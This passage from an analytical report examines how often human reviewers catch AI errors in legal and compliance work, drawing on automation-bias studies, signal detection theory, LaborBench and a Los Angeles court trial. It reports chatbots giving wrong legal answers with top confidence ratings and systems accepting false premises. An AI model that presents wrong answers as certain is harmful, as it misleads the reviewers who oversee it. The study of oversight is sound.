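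Experiments with AI advice haven't tested error rates nearly that low. The model in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the suggestions given to radiologists were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the altered recommendations in the Pakistani trial were wrong half the time. If rarity makes people less alert, these studies overstate the share of errors people would catch in a system that is wrong 2% of the time.

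### Failing to see an error and declining to object

Reviewers may have a low catch rate because they can't tell good outputs from bad ones, or because they can but object only when they are nearly certain. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects to anything above a certain level of suspicion, the threshold. *Discrimination* is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong outputs and that of correct ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

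**discrimination (d′) = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer is guessing.

The earlier hypothetical team caught 70% of errors and wrongly rejected 4% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 2.3. A weaker team might have a d′ of 1. Either team can raise its catch rate by lowering its threshold, but it then rejects more correct work:

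| False alarm rate | Catch rate when d′ is 2.3 | Catch rate when d′ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 9% |
| 4% | 70% | 23% |
| 10% | 84% | 39% |

A team that catches 48% of errors could be a capable team that is reluctant to object, or a weak one that rejects a great deal of correct work. A manager who knows only the catch rate can't tell which. A capable team needs encouragement to speak up, while a weak one needs more knowledge or better evidence. Telling the weak team to be stricter would mostly produce false alarms.

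People in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment had trouble telling wrong answers from right ones. The reported averages imply that they caught 38% of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of only 0.6. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed fair and unfair advice equally often, so they did not distinguish between the two at all.

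Rarity mainly affects the threshold, and later work by Wolfe's group explained much of the low-prevalence effect in this way. Raising the threshold when errors are rare can even be sensible. An ideal reviewer objects when the evidence for an error outweighs this quantity:

**(correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ratio of correct to wrong outputs determines how strong the evidence must be before an ideal reviewer flags an error. That ratio is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 19 when 5% are. An ideal reviewer with a d′ (the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones) of 2.3 would catch about 87% of errors in the first case and 44% in the second, with the same ability and effort.

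In compliance work, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a missed duty can lead to a fine. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer at a 5% error rate should catch about 88% of errors and accept a false alarm rate of 13%, or about 1,260 unnecessary objections on 9,500 correct outputs. Few managers would welcome that many, which is a problem if reviewers care most about their manager's reaction. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, so a false alarm may matter more to them than to the organisation.

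The theory is weak here because it treats evidence as given to the reviewer, whereas reviewers of legal text decide how much evidence to collect. Skitka's students could have discriminated perfectly by looking at the gauges. A reviewer who approves an answer without opening the statute discriminates poorly, and greater ability would not fix that.

### The catch rates side by side

The studies define success differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

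| Study | People and task | How often the output was wrong | Errors caught | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 | 24 adults watching for faults a computer missed | Computer missed 13% or 44% of faults | Over 80% when its reliability varied | Far lower when its reliability was constant |
| Skitka, silent aid, 1999 | 80 students in a flight simulation | 6 of 100 events | 59% | 97% without the aid |
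| Skitka, wrong instructions, 1999 | The aided students | 6 of 100 events | 35% | None possible |
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | People searching pictures for tools | Tool in 50%, 10% or 1% of pictures | 93%, 84%, 70% | No automation involved |
| Goddard, 2012 | Clinicians in four experiments | Counts only wrong advice | 46% | 58% right without the computer |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 80% to 82% right with good advice |
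| Heart traces, in *Black Box Warning* | Clinicians checking a computer's diagnosis | Counts only wrong diagnoses | About 75% | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | 192 laypeople questioning GPT-3.5 | 1 in 4 | 38% | 55% of all questions right alone |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, 2026 | 36 people overseeing a coding agent | Counts only defective tasks | 28%, then 51% | None |

When people had to judge a machine's advice or work, they usually caught between a fifth and a half of its errors. By that standard, the 70% in the hypothetical example near the start would be a good result. Higher rates come mostly from tasks where the person was looking for one specific thing, such as a gauge in the red, a tool in a picture or a particular heart rhythm.

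### Which results should apply to legal text

Unlike the people in these studies, legal reviewers know the subject, can look things up, and have more than ten seconds. Each of these advantages helps, but probably less than one would hope.

The cockpit results on missed events look the least relevant to a compliance analyst who only reviews, because people missed faults when they were also steering but not when they had only the gauges to watch. However, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing something and the answer was hard to verify. They link it to the mental effort a decision takes rather than to doing several things at once. Confirming that section 1423 contains a 40-times wage test takes little effort, but working out whether anything else in the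 Vermont code displaces it takes a lot. On this account, the medical results are the better guide for the second kind of check.

Looking things up should help people catch errors, but it doesn't always. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies in which people who viewed more drug references followed fewer wrong recommendations. It also describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would expose an error and make the error anyway. Something similar may have happened to the people who researched GPT-4's wrong answers and became more confident. A lawyer could likewise stop reading at the sentence that supports the AI's answer.

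There is better evidence that expertise helps. It reduced the effect of wrong advice among both radiologists and doctors diagnosing ear infections, and the most experienced of those doctors showed no net bias. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that people had probably succeeded because they had knowledge the model lacked. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI tended to do better than either alone only when the people were already better than the AI.

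That suggests using specialists on questions where they still know more than the AI, such as how a particular agency applies its own rule. A generalist who checks a fifty-state survey has no such advantage in most states. The advantage also shrinks as models improve, so a catch rate that a firm measured two years ago may overstate the share of errors its reviewers catch today.

More time is useful, but it wasn't enough for the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, who spent about seven minutes on each question. Most experiments are also too short to show whether lawyers keep any of their advantages after the two-hundredth output of the week. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they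 get used to it. They distinguish the effect of using an algorithm for the first time from the effect of *habituation*, the difference between a person who has had its help on every earlier case and one who is seeing it for the first time. With repeated use, people may come to trust a system too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn where it tends to go wrong. A small review team consists almost entirely of habituated people, so a short trial with newcomers could overestimate or underestimate how many errors the team would catch.

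Errors are also hard to count in law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is hard to prove someone relied too much on an AI when nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had cancer, but the right reading of an ambiguous exception may stay open unless a court rules on it. Studies of legal review will therefore tend to use questions with settled answers, which reviewers can often look up. The resulting catch rates will probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors on unsettled questions.

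## Which AI errors in reading statutes a reviewer can see

Reviewers probably catch some kinds of AI error more often than others. Anyone can discover an invented section number by looking it up, but an answer that leaves out a provision may look complete. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how many errors reviewers miss.

### Five kinds of error, from easy to hard

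| Error | Example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | A section number that isn't in the code | Looking it up |
| Misquotation | "May" where the statute has "shall" | Comparing the two texts |
| Misread exception or definition | Utah's rule on legal costs, read as forgiving the whole overpayment | Reading the provision and reasoning about it |
| Superseded or wrong-jurisdiction rule | Vermont's 1.5-times wage test, given as current law | Knowing the law's history and where it applies |
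| Omitted provision | A fifty-state list that leaves out Alabama | Searching again |

Invented citations have embarrassed many lawyers in court, but they are the easiest of these errors to catch. Even so, a reviewer who checks only that a reference number exists can miss one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a lawyer in a Pennsylvania case who cited a decision under the reference number of a different case, from New York.

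Liu and colleagues also planted misquotations in real briefs by replacing a word or two with synonyms, such as "exclusions" for "carve-outs". Nobody would notice this without the original, but software can compare the two texts instantly. The change does little harm in a brief, but in a statute "exclusions" could be a defined term with a different meaning.

Some simple checks are difficult in practice because the reviewer can't access the source. With search tools, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the planted misquotations but only 52.8% of the planted page-number errors, partly because page numbers are hard to find without a paid database.

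An AI can also cite a real section of a statute for a rule it invented. In a Tennessee example from Afane and colleagues, Westlaw AI reported that employers could lower their unemployment tax by making voluntary payments within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and it cited a real section. That section contains no such deadline and doesn't mention voluntary payments. A reviewer who only confirms that the link works will miss the error, but reading the section will reveal it.

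A reviewer who reads the statutory section can still miss the error when the AI has confused two similar concepts. Many states have an "alternative base period", which lets people who earned too little in the usual twelve-month period qualify for unemployment benefits on more recent wages. Kentucky's statute has an "extended base period", which lets people with a work injury count older wages. Westlaw AI counted Kentucky's rule as an alternative base period. Because the provision exists and does help people whose wages fall short, a reviewer has to know the difference between the two concepts to catch the mistake.

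A reviewer can see some misreadings only by comparing two statutes. Colorado and federal law define an employer in almost the same words, as someone who employed a person on 20 days, each in a different week. *AI for Statutory Simplification* reports that Google's Gemini gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for federal law, a difference that doesn't exist. A reviewer who checked only the Colorado entry would have found nothing wrong.

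### Old law and the wrong state's law

An AI can give a real citation and an exact quotation but still rely on the wrong rule. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its underlying authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding.

Sometimes the AI's output contains evidence of its error. STARA, the research tool that misread Michigan's food stamp provision, reported that Michigan sets benefits at 67% of a worker's after-tax weekly wage. It also quoted the words that limit this formula to benefit years before October 2000, so an alert reviewer could catch the error without looking up the statute. If a tool relies on an outdated copy of the law, the text may contain no such date.

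A provision from the wrong state can be equally hard to spot, because statutes on the same subject sound alike and rarely name their state in every section. STARA made this mistake twice, and human researchers make it too. The passage that Afane and colleagues print as Colorado's rule on part-time job searches appears to come from Connecticut's code, judging by the history notes at its end.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on a statute that had changed. Until 2018, Indian courts had wide discretion over whether to order someone to carry out a contract, and an amendment that year removed much of it. In early 2026 they gave three chatbots 60 contract disputes, ten of which depended on the amended statute or related recent developments. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On basic questions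 about offer and acceptance, the chatbots scored between eight and ten.

John and colleagues suspect that the large number of older judgments biases the models towards the old law. Their results only weakly support this. The chatbots scored eight, seven and six on damages and related questions, and each got just one more wrong on the ten questions about recent law.

Each chatbot had to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong answers a 9 or a 10. A firm that had people review only low-confidence answers would have missed all 19. The prompt asked the chatbots for a definitive verdict as a Supreme Court judge, which may have raised the scores.

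### Can a reviewer notice what isn't there?

Williams argues that reviewing an output can't reveal an omission "even in principle", because nothing in the output indicates what is missing. A reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the work. As an example, Williams cites a New York judge's complaint about AI-generated filings that ignore binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

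A reviewer cannot tell from the output alone that an AI has missed an exception, because an accurate statement of a general rule reads the same whether or not an exception exists elsewhere in the code. But reviewers usually have more information than the output.

Reviewers can catch some errors from what they already know. When asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment pay, Lexis+ AI listed three and left out Alabama. A reviewer could not tell from the list alone that a state was missing, but someone who had worked on benefits in Alabama would notice at once.

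Reviewers can also use a checklist. *AI for Statutory Simplification* explains that all state unemployment laws have to address the same minimum set of issues because they belong to a joint federal and state scheme. A reviewer can list those issues in advance and check whether the AI missed any.

A reviewer may also catch omissions by reading the cited statute. Vermont's section 1423, for example, cites the section that defines "exhaustee", and one of its subsections begins "Except as provided in subsection (c)". A reviewer who reads section 1423 learns that there is a definition and an exception, even if the AI mentioned neither. Reading the statute takes more work than reviewing only the AI's output, but far less than repeating the search.

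So Williams's claim is true of a reader who has only the output, but too strong for a specialist with the statutory code open. The specialist still can't be sure that nothing else is missing. A checklist contains only what someone thought to put on it. Cross-references often run in one direction, so a general rule may not mention an exception in a distant chapter that refers to it. Specialists are also likely to know least about unusual, oddly worded provisions, which searches tend to miss too.

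An omission is even harder to notice when the AI fills the gap with something plausible. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured how often this happens with case law. The 5,314 test items were passages from US court opinions, each with the description of a cited case blanked out. Models had to choose the right description from five candidates or answer that none applied. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

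The six general-purpose language models, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, did worst. Many of these were small, cheap models, and Demir ran them at low reasoning settings, so a stronger model with more time might do better. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option and writes no text, chose a wrong description in only 30%. However, it answered "none" in 26% of the items that had a right answer.

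In statutory work, the equivalent would be an AI that fails to find the right provision and answers confidently from a neighbouring one. The reviewer would then see an error of commission, and might reject the answer without realising that the right provision is still missing.

### LaborBench and the fifty-state survey

The most detailed evidence on AI's errors in reading statutes comes from LaborBench, a set of questions based on the US Department of Labor's survey of state unemployment law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* describes how researchers turned the columns of the 86 tables in the survey's 2023 edition into questions. One table, for example, lists the states that define "employer" differently from federal law. The researchers asked whether each state's definition differs and recorded "no" for any state not in the table. The answer key is therefore wrong wherever the department's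 attorneys overlooked a state that belonged in a table.

Afane and colleagues tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from this set. Two were AI survey products from the legal research companies Westlaw and LexisNexis. The third was STARA, which some of the researchers had helped build. STARA splits a code into provisions, attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each, and has a language model judge which provisions matter.

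| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after a recheck | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, scored only a little above the 50% that answering "yes" to everything would have scored. Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" 596 times. Lexis+ AI did so only 97 times, but it missed 71% of the provisions it should have found.

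No Alaska law allows the state to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI answered that one does and cited four real provisions, on child support deductions, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and the food stamp programme's own debt collection. All four are on related subjects but none authorises the deduction, and a reviewer has to read them all to reject the answer. Fok and Weld's argument that citations make checking quick applies much better to STARA's answer on Alabama, which cited the one section that settles the question.

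Lexis+ AI correctly left Alaska off the list, but it wrongly left off Alabama too. Reviewers might well prefer it because more of what it shows them is correct. But they would also catch fewer of its errors, because most of them are states missing from its list.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the products. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the definitions they gave the other tools. On 24 questions about who is excluded from coverage, Lexis+ AI changed half its answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

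A reviewer could use that inconsistency as a warning sign, but consistent answers can also be wrong. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven of them.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

STARA answered "yes" in 181 cases where the attorneys' survey implied "no", and these at first looked like false positives. Afane and colleagues went back to the statutes and concluded that STARA was right in 135 of these cases. For example, the survey had left out a West Virginia section that lets the state withhold unemployment pay to recover food stamp debts. Counting the 135 answers as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

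The attorneys missed nothing that STARA found in Arizona or Kentucky, but they missed nine provisions in Michigan, where the benchmark has only 31 questions. The largest group of omissions concerned when a state will forgive an overpayment. For example, the survey listed financial hardship as California's only ground for forgiveness. California's code also lets a claimant keep the money if the claimant wasn't at fault and recovery would be unfair, or if the employer's pressure led to the overpayment.

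Afane and colleagues attribute the gaps to the difficulty of the work. States use different terms for the same idea, place rules inside definitions, and word them in ways that keyword searches miss.

The published figures suggest that the attorneys missed roughly one in six "yes" cases. The survey recorded about 660, an estimate based on STARA's original scores, and STARA added another 135.

There may be more that nobody found, because the researchers didn't recheck cases where the survey and STARA both implied "no". Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method gives a rough figure here. STARA missed 69 cases that the attorneys had found, the attorneys missed 135 that STARA found, and both found about 590. If the two searches were independent, then

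**missed by both ≈ (69 × 135) ÷ 590 ≈ 16**

STARA's misses and the attorneys' misses probably weren't independent. To save computing costs, STARA used keyword filters to discard most provisions before the language model read them, so unusual wording could make it miss a provision, just as it had made the attorneys miss some. The real number is therefore probably higher than 16.

After the recheck, STARA, the best of these tools, had 69 misses and 46 false positives, so most of its remaining errors were misses. Two questions account for 24 of them, and the filters seem to be the main reason. Some other misses concern rules that exist only in regulations, which STARA didn't search. A reviewer who saw only the answers could not know about either limit.

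The recheck has two weaknesses. The people who judged the disputed cases knew which answers were STARA's, and some of them had helped build it. They also rechecked all 1,647 questions for STARA's errors only, so its 92% isn't comparable with the other tools' 58% and 64%.

A full recheck probably wouldn't raise the commercial products' scores much. On three questions where the researchers examined all the tools, only five of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and three of Lexis+ AI's eight turned out to be right. A corrected answer key would also mark a tool wrong wherever it had made the same omissions as the attorneys. On the question about programmes that let unemployed people start a business while they receive benefits, the survey had missed five states. Lexis+ AI found two of them, so it would gain two correct answers and lose three.

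Other comparisons also suggest that human work is an unreliable standard for correctness. Vals AI's *VLAIR* scored four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products were more accurate. Liu and colleagues' citation checker found several errors in briefs written before language models were in use.

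A compliance team that tests an AI against last year's manual would count some of the AI's most useful finds, the provisions the manual missed, as mistakes. Reviewers could make this worse by rejecting a provision because nobody in the department has heard of it, and the team's records would show each rejection as a caught error. To settle such a case, reviewers have to reread the statute, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI.

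### Error rates in 2026

In May 2024, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reported that legal AI tools hallucinated in at least one of every six test queries. This widely cited figure is out of date because companies have since replaced the products and models it describes.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) tested eight RAG systems on 317 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The most reliable system combined keyword search with GPT-5, a model from 2025. It hallucinated in 8.3% of answers on the civil code and 20.1% on the GDPR. The worst result was 48.3%, from a system built on a small Llama model from 2024.

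These rates depend heavily on the questions. On 142 new questions written by a legal expert, the same GPT-5 system hallucinated in 33.8% of answers on the civil code and 22.5% on the GDPR. The figures are also rough, partly because an unsupported claim may still be true. For some systems, the reported share of answers that contradict the evidence is also higher than the share with any unsupported claim, which shouldn't be possible if both measures used the same evidence.

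Most of the bad answers in the study contained a single unsupported claim. The GPT-5 system made about 18 claims in an average GDPR answer, so a reviewer could confirm 17 of them and still miss the error. A busy reviewer who checked only a sample of the claims would usually find nothing wrong.

Das and colleagues also found that many systems accept a false premise in a question. One of the questions was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. Someone who asks such a question already believes the premise, so they are a poor choice to review the answer.

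Invented citations have become rarer since 2023, but not steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About a quarter of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so reviewers have more to check.

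Most results for models released since the summer of 2026 are overall scores. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a leaderboard for a large set of legal reasoning tasks, on 1 October with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* uses 262 questions that experts wrote about US immigration law. The highest score there on 28 October was only 75.44%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

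The same model scores 13 points lower on the second test. That test seems closer to compliance work because immigration law is full of detailed rules and exceptions. Experts' marking schemes may give partial credit, so a score of 75% doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of the answers are wrong. Neither score shows how many of the errors are omissions. The LaborBench results predate all of these models, so a current model could do considerably better on a fifty-state survey than the figures for Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI suggest.

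*Where in the Loop?* (Holmes, 2025) describes a test in which EQS Group, a compliance software company, tried six models on 120 compliance tasks. The strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 85% overall. The testers found only three clear hallucinations, a rate of 0.71%, so a reviewer who looked only for made-up material would have missed nearly all the mistakes. Models did well at sorting policies and ranking risks, and worse at identifying what further information a case needed. EQS has a commercial interest in the subject, but the pattern fits the other evidence.

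### Questions on which lawyers disagree

All these rates can be measured only if someone knows the right answer. Williams observes that the correct answer to a legal task is "rarely uncontested", since it can depend on the jurisdiction, the state of legal doctrine and what the lawyer is trying to achieve.

Even the answers to LaborBench's yes-or-no questions can be disputed. A Minnesota programme lets people keep their unemployment pay while they train as entrepreneurs. The Department of Labor didn't list it as self-employment assistance, but Afane and colleagues counted it because it serves the same function, and included it among the 135 corrections. Both positions seem reasonable.

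The correct answer can also depend on a convention that isn't in the statute. Wyoming's code allows a commission to define other base periods by regulation. STARA took this to mean that Wyoming has an alternative base period, and the researchers marked it wrong because the code only authorises the commission to create one. California and Washington each had a law permitting a self-employment assistance programme but no programme. The researchers still counted both as "yes", because the department's method counts authorising laws for that question. A reviewer who didn't know the method could read all three statutes correctly and still judge the answers incorrectly.

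Sometimes the law is unsettled. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ruled that the 2018 amendment on contracts didn't apply to earlier agreements, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. John and colleagues therefore think a reliable system should warn the user that the point is open. Meta AI treated it as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. The missing warning is another omission. The answer might match one respectable view, and a reviewer who didn't know about the recall would see no reason to question it.

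*AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Williams points out that the professors were judging which answer was better for students, not which was correct. Even so, the result is some reason not to assume that the AI is wrong whenever it disagrees with a lawyer.

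When a statute has more than one plausible reading, a company can sometimes avoid having to decide between them by following the stricter one. The AI then makes an error if it omits that reading, whichever one a court eventually adopts. Otherwise, it makes sense to record disputed outputs separately from wrong ones. If two competent lawyers would disagree about one output in ten, a measured error rate of 5% depends as much on who marked the outputs as on the AI.

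## What happened when legal and compliance staff checked AI work

Researchers have run several trials of AI in legal work, but most measured speed or the quality of the finished document, not how many of the AI's errors people caught. The Los Angeles trial by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to measuring this directly. It tested a tool that helps court staff check requests for default judgment.

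### The Los Angeles trial

The task is much like compliance work. California law lists what a debt buyer must prove when it sues to collect, and the reviewer has to find the proof in the filings. Worledge and colleagues tested seven requirements. For example, the debt buyer must have sued within four years of the debtor's last payment. It must also document the "chain of title", meaning every company that has bought the debt since the original lender wrote it off.

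Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's research attorneys, and then reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Some were randomly assigned to see the AI's recommendations, which came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and linked to highlighted quotes in the filings. The other students had the same documents and list of requirements but no AI.

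The comparison covers 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total, about half the 792 that 66 students would produce by reviewing 12 cases each. Each review covered seven requirements, which makes 1,428 decisions per group. Three research assistants had independently checked each case, taking about 14 minutes per case, and their majority view served as the answer key.

Students with the AI got about 94% of requirements right, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also took 25.9% less time per requirement. The defect counts below are calculated from the published rates.

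| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Defects caught without AI | Defects caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
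| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | No defects | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | No defects | No defects |

Students without the AI made about 165 mistakes, and students with it made about 90. Wrongful rejections of good filings fell from about 143 to 76, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the improvement. Missed defects fell only from 22 to 14.

Six of the eight extra catches involved one requirement, that the company ask for no more than it claimed in its original complaint. Worledge and colleagues warn that this change comes from one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same filing. On chain of title, students caught 50% of the defects with or without the AI. On the debtor's address, their catch rate fell from 68% to 63% with the AI, a difference of one review. Every filing met two other requirements, so the trial couldn't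 show whether anyone would have noticed a defect in them.

### Did the students catch the AI's own errors?

A small team of reviewers is there to catch the AI's errors, which are different from defects in the filings. The AI's recommendation was wrong on about 104 of the 1,428 decisions, or 7%. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these errors. They chart the counts for each requirement but give no overall catch rate.

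The accuracy figures show that the students' review reduced the number of mistakes from about 104, the total if they had accepted every AI recommendation, to about 90. If, for example, they caught 60% of the AI's errors, or about 62, they would have missed the other 42. The remaining 48 mistakes would have come from overruling the AI when it was right, which would have offset most of the benefit of their corrections.

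Overall, the students were about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant. Whether the review was worth the students' time depends on which mistakes they corrected, because a missed defect can harm a debtor far more than a needless rejection burdens the court.

Students also showed some automation bias. In a few cases across the requirements, students with the AI accepted a wrong recommendation where students without it had judged correctly. The effect was small, and the benefit of following good advice outweighed it.

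The results fit Fok and Weld's argument about citations fairly well. The gains were largest on requirements where the reviewer had to search many pages for a fact. For instance, mistakes about the balance owed fell by 62%. Chain of title takes more reasoning, and the time saved there was smaller and not statistically significant.

An AI error rate of 7% is also much more realistic than the 25% to 50% common in experiments with AI advice. But the students were new to the task and used the tool for one session. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff who see the AI's recommendations every day check them less carefully.

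The trial also measured some of the task-by-task error rates that Williams finds missing. The AI was wrong about payment dates 13% of the time and about sworn declarations 2% of the time, so a reviewer short on time should check the dates first. These rates need regular updates because, as Williams notes, a model's performance can change even within a single named version.

### What the court had approved without AI

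Worledge and colleagues audited earlier judgments in 188 cases. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a lawsuit filed too late, should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. They estimate that the court may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments a year in debt cases.

Measuring a catch rate takes more than an audit of approved cases, which leaves out any the court refused. Part of this audit's sample was drawn from requests, whatever their outcome. Of 92 randomly chosen requests, six had major defects, and the court had rejected none of the 92 for failing the requirements the audit checked.

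Six defects are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches a third of such defects would miss all six about 9% of the time. Still, the result is very different from the trial, in which students without AI caught 73% of the major defects they saw.

The students had more time than the court's research attorneys, who average four minutes a case, and they had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. They were also much more willing to reject a filing, and rejected many good ones as a result. The trial can't show how much each difference mattered. But it suggests that a company should measure how well its existing human review works before deciding that AI with a few reviewers is too risky.

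### Trials that measured speed and quality

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 59 law students four assignments in the summer of 2023. Each student could use GPT-4 for two of them. GPT-4 cut the average time by 12% to 32%, depending on the assignment, and changed blind grades by −0.07 to +0.24 on a four-point scale.

In one assignment that resembled compliance work, students had to write a page of an employee handbook on the right to take breaks to pump breast milk, and find the federal and Minnesota statutes themselves. With GPT-4 they took 29 minutes instead of 37, and their average grade hardly changed. Choi and colleagues didn't measure how many of GPT-4's errors the students caught, and we can't infer it from the grades, because a student who corrected three mistakes could have handed in the same page as one who started with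 a flawless draft.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students answer questions about three legal complaints, with an AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. Highlighting alone cut the time by 30% without any loss of quality, and summaries alone made no difference. The study could not test whether students would catch bad summaries, because it used only documents whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish.

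The attorneys' ratings are more useful here than the trial itself. The two attorneys had each assessed AI summaries of 100 complaints. Both approved 58, and at least one approved 91, so they disagreed about 33. A firm that employed only one of them would have published quite different summaries depending on which one it hired.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees reviewed such summaries for correctness and writing quality. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI cut their review time from 148 to 83 seconds per document and increased their trust in the summaries. The researchers did not measure quality numerically, so the employees may have worked faster by missing more errors.

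*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring review because it counted the hallucinations in the work students submitted. Students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources; with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024; or with no AI. There were three hallucinations with Vincent, four with no AI and 11 with o1-preview, according to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from Vincent's maker, vLex.

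vLex advertised this as fewer hallucinations than humans. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* more cautiously calls the numbers for Vincent and for unaided students roughly the same. These are all escaped errors, and a catch rate also requires the number that the tools produced in the first place. Perhaps o1-preview invented more, or perhaps students checked it less carefully because its analysis seemed deeper.

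A more recent Minnesota trial ended with a task that resembles review. About 100 students used AI to revise a legal memo they had written without it. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 20 minutes, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author, a consultant, commented on a draft of the study. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

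The researchers didn't count errors caught here either. But students whose memos got worse must have accepted changes they should have rejected, even though they knew enough to have written the better version themselves. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired.

### Judges, lawyers and compliance officers

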